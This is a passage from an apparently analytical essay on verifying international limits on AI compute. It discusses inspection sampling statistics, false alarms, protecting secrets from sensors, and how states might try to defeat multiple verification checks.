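The doubtful period starts when the verifier last had good evidence that the key was safe, which may be long before anyone discovered the leak. If inspectors found the seals intact on day 40 and learned of the leak on day 90, the reports for

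4,000 chips × 50 days × 24 hours = 4.8 million chip-hours

lose their value. Unproven does not mean false. Someone else may have stolen the keys, and the prover may never have used them.

The verifier can then re-examine stored evidence from those 50 days, including power recordings and the traffic that the prover committed to through the taps' hashes. It can use better software if it has any by then.

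This step conflicts with the protection of customers' data. Baker and colleagues suggest that storing traffic only briefly, perhaps for a few days, would reduce the risk of leaks. But if the prover had deleted its traffic after a week, the verifier could check only the last 7 of the 50 days. A sampling scheme like the one Baker and colleagues suggest could be a compromise. The verifier would keep all the hashes and pick a small random sample, and the prover would keep the traffic behind that sample for much longer.

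Next, the verifier should recompute samples on hardware from different makers. If it used only the type of machine that had failed, a flaw or backdoor in that type could corrupt the check too. The differently built clusters in Cankaya's evaluation facility already provide this variety. An attacker would have to find a flaw in each cluster and make them all produce the same false result.

Because different chips round numbers differently, the verifier then has to tolerate small mismatches or imitate the original chip in software. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip takes about 10,000 times as much computing as using it. At that rate, imitating one second of the chip's work could take nearly three hours on comparable equipment, so imitation is practical only for very small samples.

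Finally, inspectors visit the machines, but they should come earlier if the prover could use the delay to remove evidence. The IAEA sometimes uses seals or cameras to "freeze" material until inspectors can measure it. A verifier could similarly seal the suspect servers on the first day and examine them later.

### How many machines to inspect

If a share *p* of the machines has a fault and inspectors examine *n* of them at random, MIRI gives the chance of finding at least one fault as

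1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With a 1% fault rate and 300 checks, this is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.951, or about 95%.

In the cluster of 10,000 accelerators, a 1% fault rate would affect 12 or 13 of the 1,250 servers, which hold about 100 accelerators. That is far too few for a large-scale project, so the 300 checks would very probably expose any tampering big enough to matter. If only 0.1% of the servers had a fault, 300 checks would have only a 26% chance of finding one.

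The formula assumes that every check of a faulty machine finds the fault. If a check finds it only half the time, the overall chance of detection falls to 78%, and the inspectors need about 600 checks to reach 95% again.

A common cause of failure is worse, because more checks cannot remove it. If there is a 5% chance that the prover has hidden its devices in a way the inspectors' method cannot detect, 300 checks together succeed about 90% of the time, and no number of checks can raise this above 95%. The inspectors would do better to examine some of the machines with a different method.

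MIRI describes several levels of inspection. Inspectors can check the outside of enclosures in most of a data centre. Opening servers interrupts their work but can reveal undeclared drives. X-rays can show differences from the official design, and taking a few machines apart in a laboratory might expose devices deep inside components. A regime could use quick checks for most of the 300 and reserve the laboratory for a handful.

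### Do more checks mean more disputes?

More checks produce more false alarms, and an alarm alone does not show whether anyone cheated. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction to illustrate the danger of acting on ambiguous evidence.

Requiring independent checks to agree can reduce false findings, because innocent faults in unrelated systems rarely happen together. Suppose, again for illustration, that each of the three checks above raises a false alarm in 1% of honest cases. False findings then occur in about 3% of honest cases if one alarm is enough for a finding, and in 0.03% if two are required. But the two-alarm rule also misses 7.2% of violations, compared with 0.4% under the one-alarm rule, even if no common cause makes the checks fail together.

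A verifier can avoid much of this trade-off by responding in stages, asking a question after one alarm and investigating after two. It also has to rule out innocent causes that would trigger several alarms at once, such as a power failure that interrupts the meters and restarts the chips.

Baker and colleagues propose a series of increasingly serious steps:

1. The verifier asks for clarification.
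2. It concentrates its checks on the suspicious site or activity.
3. It uses more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows, with the prover's cooperation.
4. In extreme cases, it demands that the prover switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation.
5. The parties that enforce the agreement impose part of a penalty, so that a prover can't get away with a long series of ambiguous violations.

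They add that studies of arms control have found permanent consultative commissions useful for settling such questions early. Similarly, the IAEA's glossary says that an anomaly from a seal or camera does not necessarily mean that someone has removed material, and that inspectors settle the matter by verifying the material itself.

This reply is convincing for occasional alarms but less so for current power monitors, which could raise thousands of false alarms a day on a large cluster. No commission could discuss that many, so the monitors have to become far more accurate before a regime can use them this way.

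### Do more sensors expose more secrets?

Every tap or meter could also be used for spying, so a prover under six kinds of monitoring has six kinds of equipment to worry about. Collecting detailed evidence but disclosing little of it addresses much of this concern. The taps send out only hashes, and a test in an isolated facility can return only a yes or no. Similarly, a verifier could keep detailed power recordings at the site and send out only alarms.

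The prover also has to trust the devices themselves. Baker and colleagues recommend simple, open designs that are the same for all parties, with thorough examinations of random samples. This makes the equipment easier to vet, but a flaw in the shared design would make every copy vulnerable. Different designs from different suppliers reduce this risk but give the prover more to examine. A reasonable compromise would be to use two or three very simple designs for the most important sensors.

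Sharing equipment with the operator can also compromise the independence of an inspector's conclusions. The IAEA allows joint use of some instruments, but only with extra measures to protect that independence.

### Could a state defeat several checks together?

A state can pressure the chip designers, guards, builders and employees involved in every check, so it is the prover most likely to create a common cause of failure on purpose.

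Cankaya replies that such a state has a difficult task. It would have to defeat all the defences at the same time in every attempt. Silencing the monitors would not be enough, because the verifier would notice missing data, so the state would have to make them produce false evidence that also survives later checks. For a detection probability *q*, a loss *L* if caught and a gain *G* from cheating, the violation does not pay if

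*q* × *L* > *G*.

With the illustrative 5.4% miss rate, *q* is about 0.95, and a loss only slightly larger than the gain would be enough to deter cheating. But a state that has found a common cause and tested it on a copy knows that its own *q* is much lower, so the average over all possible provers does not deter it.

A regime can respond by keeping the prover unsure whether cheating would be detected. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of the checks for outside review and keeping others confidential. Random sampling and the possibility of better software in future also keep the prover unsure, because it cannot test a way of cheating against them in advance.

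People are another source of uncertainty, because anyone who notices a violation might report it. The developers of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini publicly listed 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors respectively, and these lists probably omit many others who might notice a violation. But a state could restrict the secret to a small, carefully vetted group. Baker and colleagues also expect that automation may reduce the number of people involved, which would make a report less likely. They suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to report violations too, although humans could remove that behaviour.

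Scher and Thiergart argue that greater physical access can often replace technical methods that are not ready. They also describe a safeguard that limits what a prover can do even if nobody detects the cheating. Operators would divide accelerators into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. The slow links could carry text to and from users but not the large updates that chips exchange during training. A stolen key would not make these links faster, so the limit would hold even if every attestation report were false. Inspectors would still have to confirm that nobody had added cables, and better methods of training over slow connections could gradually weaken the limit.
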